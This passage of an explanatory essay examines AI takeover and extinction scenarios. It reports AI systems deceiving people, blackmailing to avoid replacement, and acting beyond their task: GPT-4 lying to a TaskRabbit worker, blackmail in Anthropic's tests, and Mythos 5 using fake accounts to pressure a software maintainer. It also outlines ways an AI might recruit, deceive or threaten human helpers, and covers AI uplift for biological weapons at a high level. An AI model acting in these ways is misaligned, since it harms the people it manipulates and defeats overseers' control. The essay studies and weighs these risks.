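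If *AI 2027* is right that AI systems are given power before they attack, a violent attack would come too late to serve as a warning. The most relevant evidence would be whether governments and companies give important powers to AI systems that they cannot check. If Clymer is right, the AI has to defeat governments that can still fight back, so evidence about weapons, public health and military resilience matters much more.

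The stories also differ on what happens when there are several powerful AIs. Fear of rivals pushes both Sable and U3 to act early, which is close to Christiano's view that conflict among AIs is the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover. In *AI 2027* the American and Chinese systems avoid conflict by making a deal that benefits them and harms humanity. Some of U3's rivals are on people's side, which might make a world with several competing AIs safer, but nobody believes their warnings.

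In *AI 2027*, the Sable story and Clymer's story, the dangerous system thinks in long lists of numbers that people can't read, which makes its plans much easier to hide. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that if the AIs that automate AI research still thought mostly in honest, readable English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and *AI 2027* would be considerably more optimistic.

### Forecast, illustration or warning?

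Clymer calls the story "my worst nightmare" and says it is not a prediction. Clymer did not expect AI to improve as quickly as it does in the story, and by its timetable most of humanity would be dead by now. The dates also conflict, because the war begins in July 2026 but the biological attack two weeks later takes place in June. Clymer was 22, had not seriously studied biology since high school, and warns that the guesses about how such an AI would act are "probably wildly off." The story is best read as an attempt to make a fear concrete, and it is weak evidence that this particular attack would work.

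Critch and Tsimerman offer their stories as a warning. They say the events are not inevitable, and they hope that describing them publicly will build support for preventing them. They don't estimate how likely any of the stories is.

Yudkowsky and Soares are very confident about how their scenario ends, but not about its details. On the book's website, *Resources for Part II* says that the scenario "isn't a prediction", and that even a series of plausible choices soon adds up to an unlikely path. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they say they picked an "especially slow and comprehensible" version. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* says that a more careful Galvanic would have made the story less realistic, and harder to write because it would have needed an even smarter AI.

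Yudkowsky and Soares predict that humanity would lose to a superintelligence if the race to build one continues. They compare this to playing chess against Stockfish, a very strong computer program, where you can't predict its moves but can predict that you will lose. The comparison is a good answer to people who reject the conclusion because one step of the Sable story seems unlikely. But it assumes that the AI would be playing against humanity, and it doesn't show that the winner would kill everyone. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* describes the advanced technology in the last chapter as their "actual best guess" about what is physically possible, so the technology is closer to a forecast than the events that lead up to it.

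*AI 2027* is the only one of the four scenarios written as a forecast. It aims for "predictive accuracy" and draws on trends in AI progress, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and then worked out the most likely way people could have stayed in control. The story up to the end of 2026 relies heavily on extending existing trends, and the authors say their uncertainty increases substantially after that. When the story reaches the committee's vote, they compare their task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

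The AI 2027 team has revised its dates several times. In November 2025 it added a note that 2027 had been its most likely single year for AGI, but its median estimates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, later revising the figure to about 75 percent, and found most of the descriptive predictions on schedule. This early part of the scenario is clearly testable, although critics say that stories like these are not.

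More recently, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines automated coding as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

A bigger change came on November 10, 2026, after METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that, if METR is right, the AI-driven part of the speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial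 deliberate slowdown. METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

These revisions are about how fast AI is improving. They make the first half of *AI 2027* more believable than it seemed in early 2026, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an AI would deceive its makers for years, gain control of two governments and then kill everyone. The authors don't treat that ending as inevitable. Their next scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

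## How might an AI get people to help it?

An AI is software that runs on machines people own and repair. It can write messages, move money and operate equipment that someone has connected to a network, but without reliable robots it can't pick anything up. People therefore do a lot of the work in the scenarios. In *AI 2027* they build the factories, and in the Sable story a researcher unknowingly starts the outbreak. Researchers at RAND list the ability to persuade or deceive people as one of four things an AI would need to cause extinction.

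Companies already pay people to run the power plants and data centers that an AI would need, and those people would probably keep working even if the AI had its own plans. It is much less clear that an AI could get people to do the work it needed for an attack.

### From one unwitting worker to a list of methods

The idea that an AI could get people to do physical tasks for it goes back at least to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which describes how a very intelligent program might quickly acquire machines of its own. In the essay's example, the AI needs only one person on the internet whom it has "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story". That person does some physical work without understanding what it is for. The work gives the AI the beginnings of a very advanced technology, and after that it no longer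 depends on people.

The helper in this story doesn't knowingly hurt anyone, and the killing comes later, so the AI only has to find one person on the internet who will do an odd job for a stranger. It also has to design a new technology that works almost at once. There is more reason to doubt that it could do this than that it could find a helper.

Bostrom repeated Yudkowsky's example in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which also lists social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" an AI might have. An AI with this ability could recruit supporters, talk its guards into releasing it, or persuade governments to adopt a policy.

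*What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?*, an article by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, lists persuading or coercing people as one of seven ways an AI could gain power. The other six are hacking, getting money, gaining wider social influence, developing technology, improving its own abilities, and acquiring the means of destruction. The list draws on Carlsmith's 2021 report. The techniques can support one another. For example, stolen money can pay for labor, and an AI that is good at deceiving people will find most of the other techniques easier. The AI in this account may depend on people for years, unlike Yudkowsky's, which needs a person only once.

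The same article retells another story from Bostrom's book, this one without recruited helpers. Researchers test an AI in a closed environment, find nothing wrong and connect it to the internet. The economy booms. Then one day everyone dies, perhaps because the AI has secretly made a biological or chemical weapon. The story explains why the researchers trusted the AI, but not who or what did the physical work. Automated machines, which the AI had been improving all over the world, might have done it. If they didn't, the AI would have needed human helpers, whom the story leaves out.

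### Five kinds of influence

The published accounts propose five broad ways in which an AI could get help.

- Payment: the AI hires someone, as any employer might. 80,000 Hours suggests that it could get the money by theft, by trading, or by selling products and services.
- Deception about the purpose: the helper believes the work is for something good or ordinary. The laboratory workers in Clymer's story think they are helping to cure Alzheimer's disease.
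- Threats: the AI uses blackmail or the prospect of violence. Critch and Tsimerman's AI adds a hint of physical danger to a bribe.
- Promises of power: a person or a government helps because it expects to come out ahead of others. The promise may be false.
- Sincere loyalty: the helper knows that an AI is behind the work and wants it to succeed. 80,000 Hours mentions appeals to morality and ideology, and in Critch and Tsimerman's story a large minority of people accept two AIs as their rulers.

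A deceived helper can act in good conscience because the job looks harmless. A loyal helper knows much more and has to put the AI's success ahead of other people's interests, or believe that the two coincide. Paid or threatened helpers may know a lot or very little. A helper might not know that the client is an AI, that the work is harmful, or both. Someone deceived only about the client could still refuse a job that looks dangerous.

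When an AI gets people to help it by promising them power, misalignment can be hard to tell from misuse. If a general seized a country with an AI's help, other people might not know until much later whether the coup served the general's plan or the AI's.

### How persuasive are AI systems?

The oldest test of AI persuasion is a role-playing game first played in 2002. Yudkowsky played an AI locked inside a computer, and a volunteer played a guard confident that no argument would lead to its release. They talked by text. Yudkowsky won the first two games, and later won one of three more with higher stakes. He never published the conversations, so outsiders can't judge whether his arguments would have worked on anyone who had something real to lose.

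Recent experiments are far larger, but they measure changes of opinion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the largest and announced its publication in the journal *Science* on December 4, 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part. They discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models, which argued about 707 issues in all, and the researchers compared their opinions with those of people no model had tried to persuade. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

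Lin and colleagues found smaller effects among American voters in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which *Nature* published the same month. About two months before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. The one for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points.

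AI systems can also be more persuasive than people. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues ran an online quiz with 1,242 participants. A human or an AI model tried to persuade the quiz takers to choose particular answers, and the human persuaders could earn a bonus for success. The AI succeeded more often, whether it argued for the right answer or a wrong one.

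These are good experiments on opinion, but none comes close to testing recruitment. A participant risks nothing by agreeing more strongly with a policy, and would lose a little money at most by picking the wrong answer in a quiz. A recruit might have to keep a secret, break the law or take a serious physical risk, and would have weeks to reconsider.

It is also hard to tell from the average effects whether an AI could recruit helpers. To win an election, an AI would need to shift many people's views slightly, but recruiting a few helpers would require a much larger effect on each of them. An average shift of 10 points could mean that almost everyone moved slightly or that some people moved a great deal. Critics are right that the measured effects are modest, but a few people could still move much further than the average.

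### AI systems that hire and deceive people

An AI that needs physical work done could advertise a job, and may not have to change anyone's opinions. Since early February 2026 a website called RentAHuman has offered AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) a way to hire people. Its suggested jobs include inspecting a shop front, collecting a package and documenting an event. In The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, the founder reported 10,000 users within 48 hours, though The Decoder thought the site was probably a joke. By December 2026 RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles.

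People with a profile on RentAHuman don't necessarily find work, however. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of the site's listings on February 20, found that the figure of 12,049 on the homepage was best understood as the total number of workers that all past listings had asked for, not the number of jobs on offer that day. People can also post jobs through the site's web page, so a listing doesn't necessarily come from an AI.

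The study found that some requests came through software connections and that some people were abusing the site. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, says researchers would have to repeat the measurement on other sites and at other times before drawing conclusions about how common such requests and abuse are. It also raises the questions of who is liable when an agent's instructions are illegal or dangerous, and whether workers have knowingly agreed to work for an AI. The site is relevant to the extinction scenarios because it shows that an AI doesn't need a secret network to offer people work, but it provides no evidence that any AI has hired someone for its own purposes.

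The best-known case of an AI deceiving a hired worker comes from tests of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was checking whether the model could gather resources and avoid shutdown. In one test, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked, partly as a joke, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one, and replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle.

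A researcher suggested TaskRabbit to GPT-4 and operated the website on its behalf, though people often tell this story as if the model had thought of the plan and carried it out alone. OpenAI reported that the model was ineffective at the larger task of copying itself and gathering resources. GPT-4 did come up with the lie, and it worked, but it misled the worker only about who the client was, and the job itself was trivial.

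An AI might also use threats, and there is some evidence about this. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models. Each model managed email for a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and models from several other companies did so in most runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to prevent its replacement, and no real person received a threat. The experiment shows that a model may try blackmail, but it doesn't measure how often people would give in or report it.

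Evidence on loyalty comes from ordinary life. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its chatbot in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some described the model as a friend. This shows that people can become attached to an AI and act together on its behalf, but asking a company to bring back a product they liked is very far from helping an AI against other people. Promises of power have the least direct evidence of the five, since no comparable experiment tests whether officials would accept such an offer from an AI.

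### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 an AI deceived real people without anyone having suggested it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model went beyond the task and acted on the live internet against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

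In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project unrelated to the test. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the model created fake accounts and used them to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer recognized that the code was malicious and refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI said it had never seen "deception of this severity".

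The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In several runs, a set-up mistake led the model to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Nobody had told the models what they must not do online. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), clearer instructions might have "prevented the observed behaviours". These conditions don't fully explain what happened, because Mythos 5 also behaved this way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

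Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it really took them for characters, the incident would be weaker evidence of how it treats people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for AISI. They took the notes the model had been working from just before it submitted the malicious change and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue from the edited notes in a simulation with no internet connection.

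After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, correctly, that an attack would harm a real person and fell outside the task when the researchers asked it directly. But when they let it continue the challenge, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", because its errors about the maintainer always favored the conclusion that it could continue. They admit that the model's account of its reasoning is hard to verify.

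The researchers also tested eight models in 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The rate was 1 percent or less for the other four. The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs the model wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

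Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so they might have behaved better partly because they thought they were being watched. When the newer models stopped, they had usually reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 had usually run into practical obstacles. Mythos 5's behavior is worrying evidence against Thorstad's hope that training gives AI systems something like human scruples, at least for this model on this kind of task.

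### Would people help with mass killing?

To recruit people, an AI must be willing to deceive or pressure them, and they must then do what it wants. The July incident is fairly strong evidence that an AI can be willing to deceive people. Nobody had told the AI to deceive anyone, but it invented false identities to get past a real person. However, it was apparently trying to finish a task that people had given it, and it had no evident long-term goal of its own, which an AI would need to plan secretly over several years. Järviniemi and colleagues' findings also come only from hacking challenges, and the researchers don't claim that models would behave the same way elsewhere.

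The evidence about people is much thinner. The TaskRabbit worker did a harmless job for GPT-4, and the maintainer refused a harmful request. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they fit the expectation that people are more careful when a request looks dangerous. AISI credits much of the outcome to human judgment and standard security habits, but warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and that the same vigilance might not stop a more capable system.

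To recruit people for mass killing, an AI would have to go further than it did in these cases in several ways at once. It would have to deceive people for months and get them to do work much harder and more dangerous than solving a puzzle, and nobody who discovered the truth could be in a position to stop the plan. The existing cases don't show how often all of this would happen together, but they do show that an AI can try to manipulate people without being told to.

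Conscience is the most obvious reason to doubt that people would knowingly help. Very few people want everyone to die, and a helper who understood the plan would usually expect to die too, along with their family. Money and promises of power would then be poor motives, because the helper wouldn't live to benefit from them. Threats would also be weak, since a helper who expected to die anyway would have little to gain by giving in. Loyalty could in principle still motivate someone, but they would have to value the AI's success more than human life.

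The least plausible part of the idea is therefore that people would knowingly help the AI, and in the Sable story and Clymer's story it relies on people it has deceived. This answers the objection about conscience, but the stories then depend on whether such dangerous work could look harmless to the people doing it. Experts on weapons and laboratories can judge this better than experts on persuasion.

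Suspicion and leaks are harder to answer, because an AI that approaches more people is more likely to find helpers but also more likely to be reported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI approached a million people, that one in 100,000 agreed to help, and that one in a thousand of the others went to the authorities. The AI would have ten helpers, and the authorities would have about a thousand reports. The same problem applies when defenders of the scenarios argue, as they sometimes do, that an AI could take over the world if it were as persuasive as the most gifted politicians and could hold vast numbers of conversations at once.

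However, the leaked memo in *AI 2027* and the rival AIs' warnings in Clymer's story don't stop the AI. These events are invented, but it is reasonable to think that a warning helps only if somebody believes it and has both the power and the will to act. People are probably more likely to ignore a warning when the AI is earning a lot of money or when a rival country has one too.

Another reply is that a superintelligence might be much better at persuasion than any model researchers have tested, just as it might be better at science. This is possible but hard to test. Persuasion may also have limits that intelligence can't remove, because some people will not commit a terrible act however good the argument is, and others will never read the message.

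A reader of the 80,000 Hours article on the Effective Altruism Forum objected more broadly that stories in which everyone suddenly dies seem to assume the AI knows everything and makes no mistakes. The reader argued that no plan in history has worked that perfectly, and that an AI would have no data from earlier attempts to subjugate all of humanity. If people discovered such a plan, the reader thought, the AI would end up at war with the rest of the world. It would lose that war today because it needs electricity and people don't, and because nearly all military equipment has parts that people must operate by hand.

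This objection is strongest against a weak AI that depends on strangers to keep its secret. It is weaker against *AI 2027*, where most of the help is legal, well paid and public. Engineers and officials build factories and connect weapons because their employers and governments have decided to do so. The AI in that scenario has far less need to persuade individuals, but institutions must keep trusting it.

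## Why do so many scenarios involve a biological weapon?

An artificial disease appears in three of the four longer scenarios (*AI 2027*, the Sable story and Clymer's story), even though their authors disagree about much else.

One reason is that a disease spreads by itself, while bombs and drones kill only where someone sends them. An AI with few machines and few helpers might therefore hope that a single biological attack would have effects around the world. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, almost every AI leader whom its reporters asked in private named the same fear, a pathogen "spreading too silently, widely and quickly to stop." Axios calls this plausible but not likely, and the attacker it describes is a person who uses an AI.

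A disease also leaves power plants, chip factories and data centers standing. An AI that depends on computers would have good reason to avoid a nuclear war. In Clymer's scenario, the AI, U3, starts a war but hopes it will stay conventional. Disease's advantage is only partial, because the machines would soon fail if nobody were left to maintain them.

The third reason is that people feared biological weapons long before they feared AI. The United States and the Soviet Union both ran large weapons programs before agreeing to a worldwide ban in 1972, as Pillay (2024) recounts in *AI Could One Day Engineer a Pandemic, Experts Warn*. A writer who needs a believable means of mass killing doesn't have to invent one, and readers who lived through COVID-19 need little explanation. This familiarity explains why biological weapons are so common in the scenarios, but it isn't evidence that they would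 work. Writers also draw on the same worries and often on each other, so scenarios that involve a disease are not independent findings.

### A person using an AI, or an AI using people

Swoboda and colleagues discuss biological weapons under accidents and misuse, although misaligned AI gets more attention in the literature on extinction. Nearly all the research on AI and biological weapons is also about misuse. Researchers try to measure uplift, which is how much an AI improves a person's ability to do a task compared with other help, such as an internet search. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly tried to make biological weapons, and Pillay reports that it failed because it lacked technical expertise. A similar group might get further if an AI could supply that expertise.

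In the extinction scenarios, the AI pursues its own goal and relies on people for the physical work, so evidence about people misusing AI is relevant to only some of the steps.

### Does AI help beginners in the laboratory?

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI systems match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of virology experts at solving laboratory problems on paper. Bengio and colleagues are much less sure what this means for actual risk. Making a weapon also takes equipment, materials and practical skill. Realistic experiments could break national laws or international treaties, so researchers usually test whether AI helps people with harmless stand-in tasks. Earlier such studies mostly found that it helped little or not at all, but a more recent one found that it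 helped substantially.

A researcher writing for METR (2026) explained that the gap between test scores and practical help prompted a much larger experiment in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on laboratory tasks without a teacher. The models ran without the filters that companies normally use to block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the result.

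Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference is too small to be meaningful, but with so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The result is compatible with anything from AI users being much less likely to succeed than internet users to their being about 2.6 times as likely.

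The trial found signs that AI helped modestly. The AI group tended to get further before failing, and Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the data were also consistent with no benefit. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, calls this a positive trend. By the end, participants with AI thought it had helped them less than they had believed early on, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

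Results were very different on biology problems that required no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. On three of the four problem sets where a comparison was possible, they also beat experts who had only the internet. Together, the two studies suggest that AI helps people a great deal with answering hard questions and, at least in 2025, much less with putting the answers into practice.

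A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills people learn only by practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations from the 153-person trial and found that another cause was the models' often wrong advice. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial is therefore good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but much weaker evidence about those on sale now. The conversations alone can't show how many more people would have finished if they had received better advice, because a lack of practical skill might still have stopped them.

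Even a large effect in a laboratory would not raise the risk of disaster by the same proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future version of the trial in which AI made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. An attacker also needs the will to do harm and must avoid being caught, and most outbreaks end without becoming worldwide disasters.

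### What the studies show about a misaligned AI

Some of this evidence applies whether the plan is a terrorist's or an AI's. A plan that relies on bad advice from an AI will probably fail in either case. The errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found would also have been a problem for a misaligned AI in 2025, and more accurate models remove an obstacle for both. Practical work is difficult for both too, because an AI without capable robots has to rely on people to do it.

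The trial's low completion rate is a weaker objection to the Sable story and Clymer's story than to the fear of a lone amateur. The people in the trial were beginners who knew what they were trying to achieve, while the helpers in both stories are trained researchers who have a false idea of what their work is for. The trial doesn't measure what trained people could do with an AI's help, and no uplift study tests whether a deceived team would work for months without noticing that something was wrong.

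Zhang also found that AI models working alone often did better than the beginners using them, which suggests that users don't get everything they could out of a model. A study of users may therefore underestimate what an AI could contribute to a project it was directing, although Zhang's finding comes only from problems on a computer.

None of these studies is about the motives of AI systems. A good textbook also gives uplift, and it has no goals. Evidence that AI systems can provide dangerous knowledge makes it more important that their goals are acceptable, but it doesn't show that their goals are bad.

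### Why AI companies strengthened their safeguards

In August 2024, experts quoted by Pillay thought that existing biological AI models probably didn't "substantially contribute" to biological risk, though future ones might. Within about a year, the largest AI companies were treating the danger as a practical problem. Anthropic was the first. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections against helping with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. It explained that its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure the model needed. It could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to develop such weapons.

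OpenAI and Google DeepMind also took extra precautions in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI described its decision as precautionary because it lacked "definitive evidence" that its models had become dangerous. The companies said they couldn't rule out that chatbots can produce biological weapons, but news reports sometimes treat the precautions as proof that they can.

Anthropic has since become more definite. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, says that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The company thinks the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, though it is somewhat uncertain about this. The second judgment matters more for extinction. No known weapon has come anywhere near killing everyone, so an extinction scenario has to assume a new one.

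The safeguards can hinder medical research, which draws on the same knowledge. To reduce false alarms, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5 in August 2026 so that it blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests (Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The company continued to block research that could serve both medicine and weapons. The current public version, Fable 5.2, also has strong biology safeguards, and organizations that want the less restricted Mythos 5.2 for medical research have to apply for access (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). The safeguards are imperfect, however. About 90 percent of the participants in Zhang's study reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models they used.

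These filters were built to protect against a user who asks for dangerous help, not a model pursuing its own goal. Anthropic rates that second danger separately. In the September document, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, not because of anything related to biology.

### The June 2026 letter

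On June 4, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking American legislators to require companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to run safety checks on orders and customers and keep records. Many of the larger sellers already do this voluntarily. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organize the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

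The letter has an unusually broad group of signatories. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction, but its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, signed this letter. Other signatories include several DNA companies, many biologists, and Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book that criticizes exaggerated claims about AI.

They could agree because the letter commits its signatories to much less than the 2023 statement did. It doesn't mention extinction or AI systems with their own goals. The signatories call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and see "a real possibility" that AI will make a lack of knowledge less of a barrier to attackers. They add that the case for the checks doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. Axios fairly described the letter as a warning about AI-derived biological weapons, but a person can sign it and still think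 that a misaligned AI will never kill anyone.

### What does the 12 percent mean?

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts saw each other's anonymous reasoning between rounds and could change their answers. On average, they gave a 12 percent chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030.

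A catastrophe in this survey meant, for example, more than a million deaths (about one person in 8,000) or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The category also included non-biological events, such as mass killing with autonomous weapons or a cyberattack that killed nobody but cost more than $100 billion. The survey therefore gives no separate figure for biological weapons and no estimate of extinction from any of these causes.

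The 12 percent figure applies if governments and companies make reasonable, affordable efforts to reduce the risk. It rises to 21 percent if they carry on as they are. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so neither figure is an average across all 272 of them.

Saeri and colleagues asked separately about "dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities that could lead to mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, and the figure was also 12 percent. Adding the two figures would be a mistake because an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in either category. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against combining them. AI misalignment was a separate category, at 9 percent with precautions.

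The estimate depends heavily on how catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues point to forecasting tournaments in which a catastrophe had to kill far more people, 800 million in one case. Estimates for 2030 in those tournaments ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. Different people answered different questions, so the gap can't be attributed to the definition alone, but the gap is still a good reason not to quote the 12 percent in an argument about extinction.

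### From a terrible pandemic to extinction

The main objection to the biological route is that even an extremely bad pandemic would leave survivors. A disease that killed 99 percent of people would still leave about 80 million alive. Pillay notes that diseases that spread between people tend to become less deadly as they become more contagious. People also change their behavior when others around them are dying.

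Thorstad, who also doubts that AI systems will seek power over humanity, has made the fullest case that writers overstate the biological danger. In *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad (2023) disputes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that biology could threaten humanity's existence. Ord argues that as biological technology becomes available to thousands or millions of times more people, those people are more likely to include one of the very few who want a worldwide catastrophe.

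Ord's argument is a good reason to expect more attempted biological attacks, and perhaps more successful ones, but it is a much weaker reason to think that any attack could kill everyone. More attackers don't make the worst possible disease any worse, and someone who wanted to kill all of humanity would still have to reach scattered survivors.

Thorstad also argues that most experts think the existential risk from biology this century is quite low, and that others should defer to them. A reader who generally admired Thorstad's work replied that the evidence for this expert view was thin, since it came from one group of health researchers, a panel convened by a member of that group, and one other team. The reader accepted that Thorstad might still be right about what most experts think. The reply weakens the appeal to expert authority but doesn't address the objection about survivors.

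Others answer that even a small chance of extinction deserves a lot of attention because so much is at stake, including everyone who might live in the future. Thorstad responds in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that calculations of the value of reducing this risk are often inflated. They may count the risk over humanity's whole future when an action reduces it only for a limited period. They may also ignore other dangers, which make it less likely that humanity would have a very long future even if it survived this one. Finally, they may neglect how the size of the population changes over time. This dispute is about how much it is worth spending to prevent extinction, and it doesn't settle whether a biological weapon could kill everyone.

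A more direct reply is that past diseases are a poor guide because nobody designed them to kill as many people as possible. This weakens the historical evidence that some people would survive, but it isn't evidence that everyone would die.

The reply that best fits the AI scenarios is that an AI could follow a disease with other attacks. A human group that released a disease would be in danger from it and might never get a second chance, whereas an AI can't fall ill and could keep acting while governments collapsed. It could send machines after the survivors, as in *AI 2027*. Making this reply means conceding the sceptics' main point, because the disease no longer has to kill everyone. Studies of beginners in a laboratory also can't show whether an AI would have such machines.

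## What did RAND find when it tested three routes?

Many doubts about extinction scenarios concern the survivors, because people live far apart and whatever kills most of them still has to reach the rest. RAND, the American research institute, took up this problem in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. The three, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity." They reasoned, as Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, that people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have.

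A single convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but failing to find one would fall well short of proving it, because the team examined only nuclear war, disease and climate change. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report at length and calls the work a wargame, but Vermeer describes an analysis, not an exercise with players.

The RAND team counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not a worldwide catastrophe or the collapse of society. Critch and Tsimerman's definition of omnicide includes events that kill almost everyone, so a disaster that left a few hundred thousand people alive could count as omnicide but not as extinction under RAND's definition.

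The team also asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. This let them avoid the dispute about motives, but it means the study can't be used to estimate how likely extinction is, since an AI might be able to kill everyone and never want to.

### Nuclear war

The world's nine nuclear powers together have more than 12,000 warheads. The RAND team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI gained the ability to launch them all.

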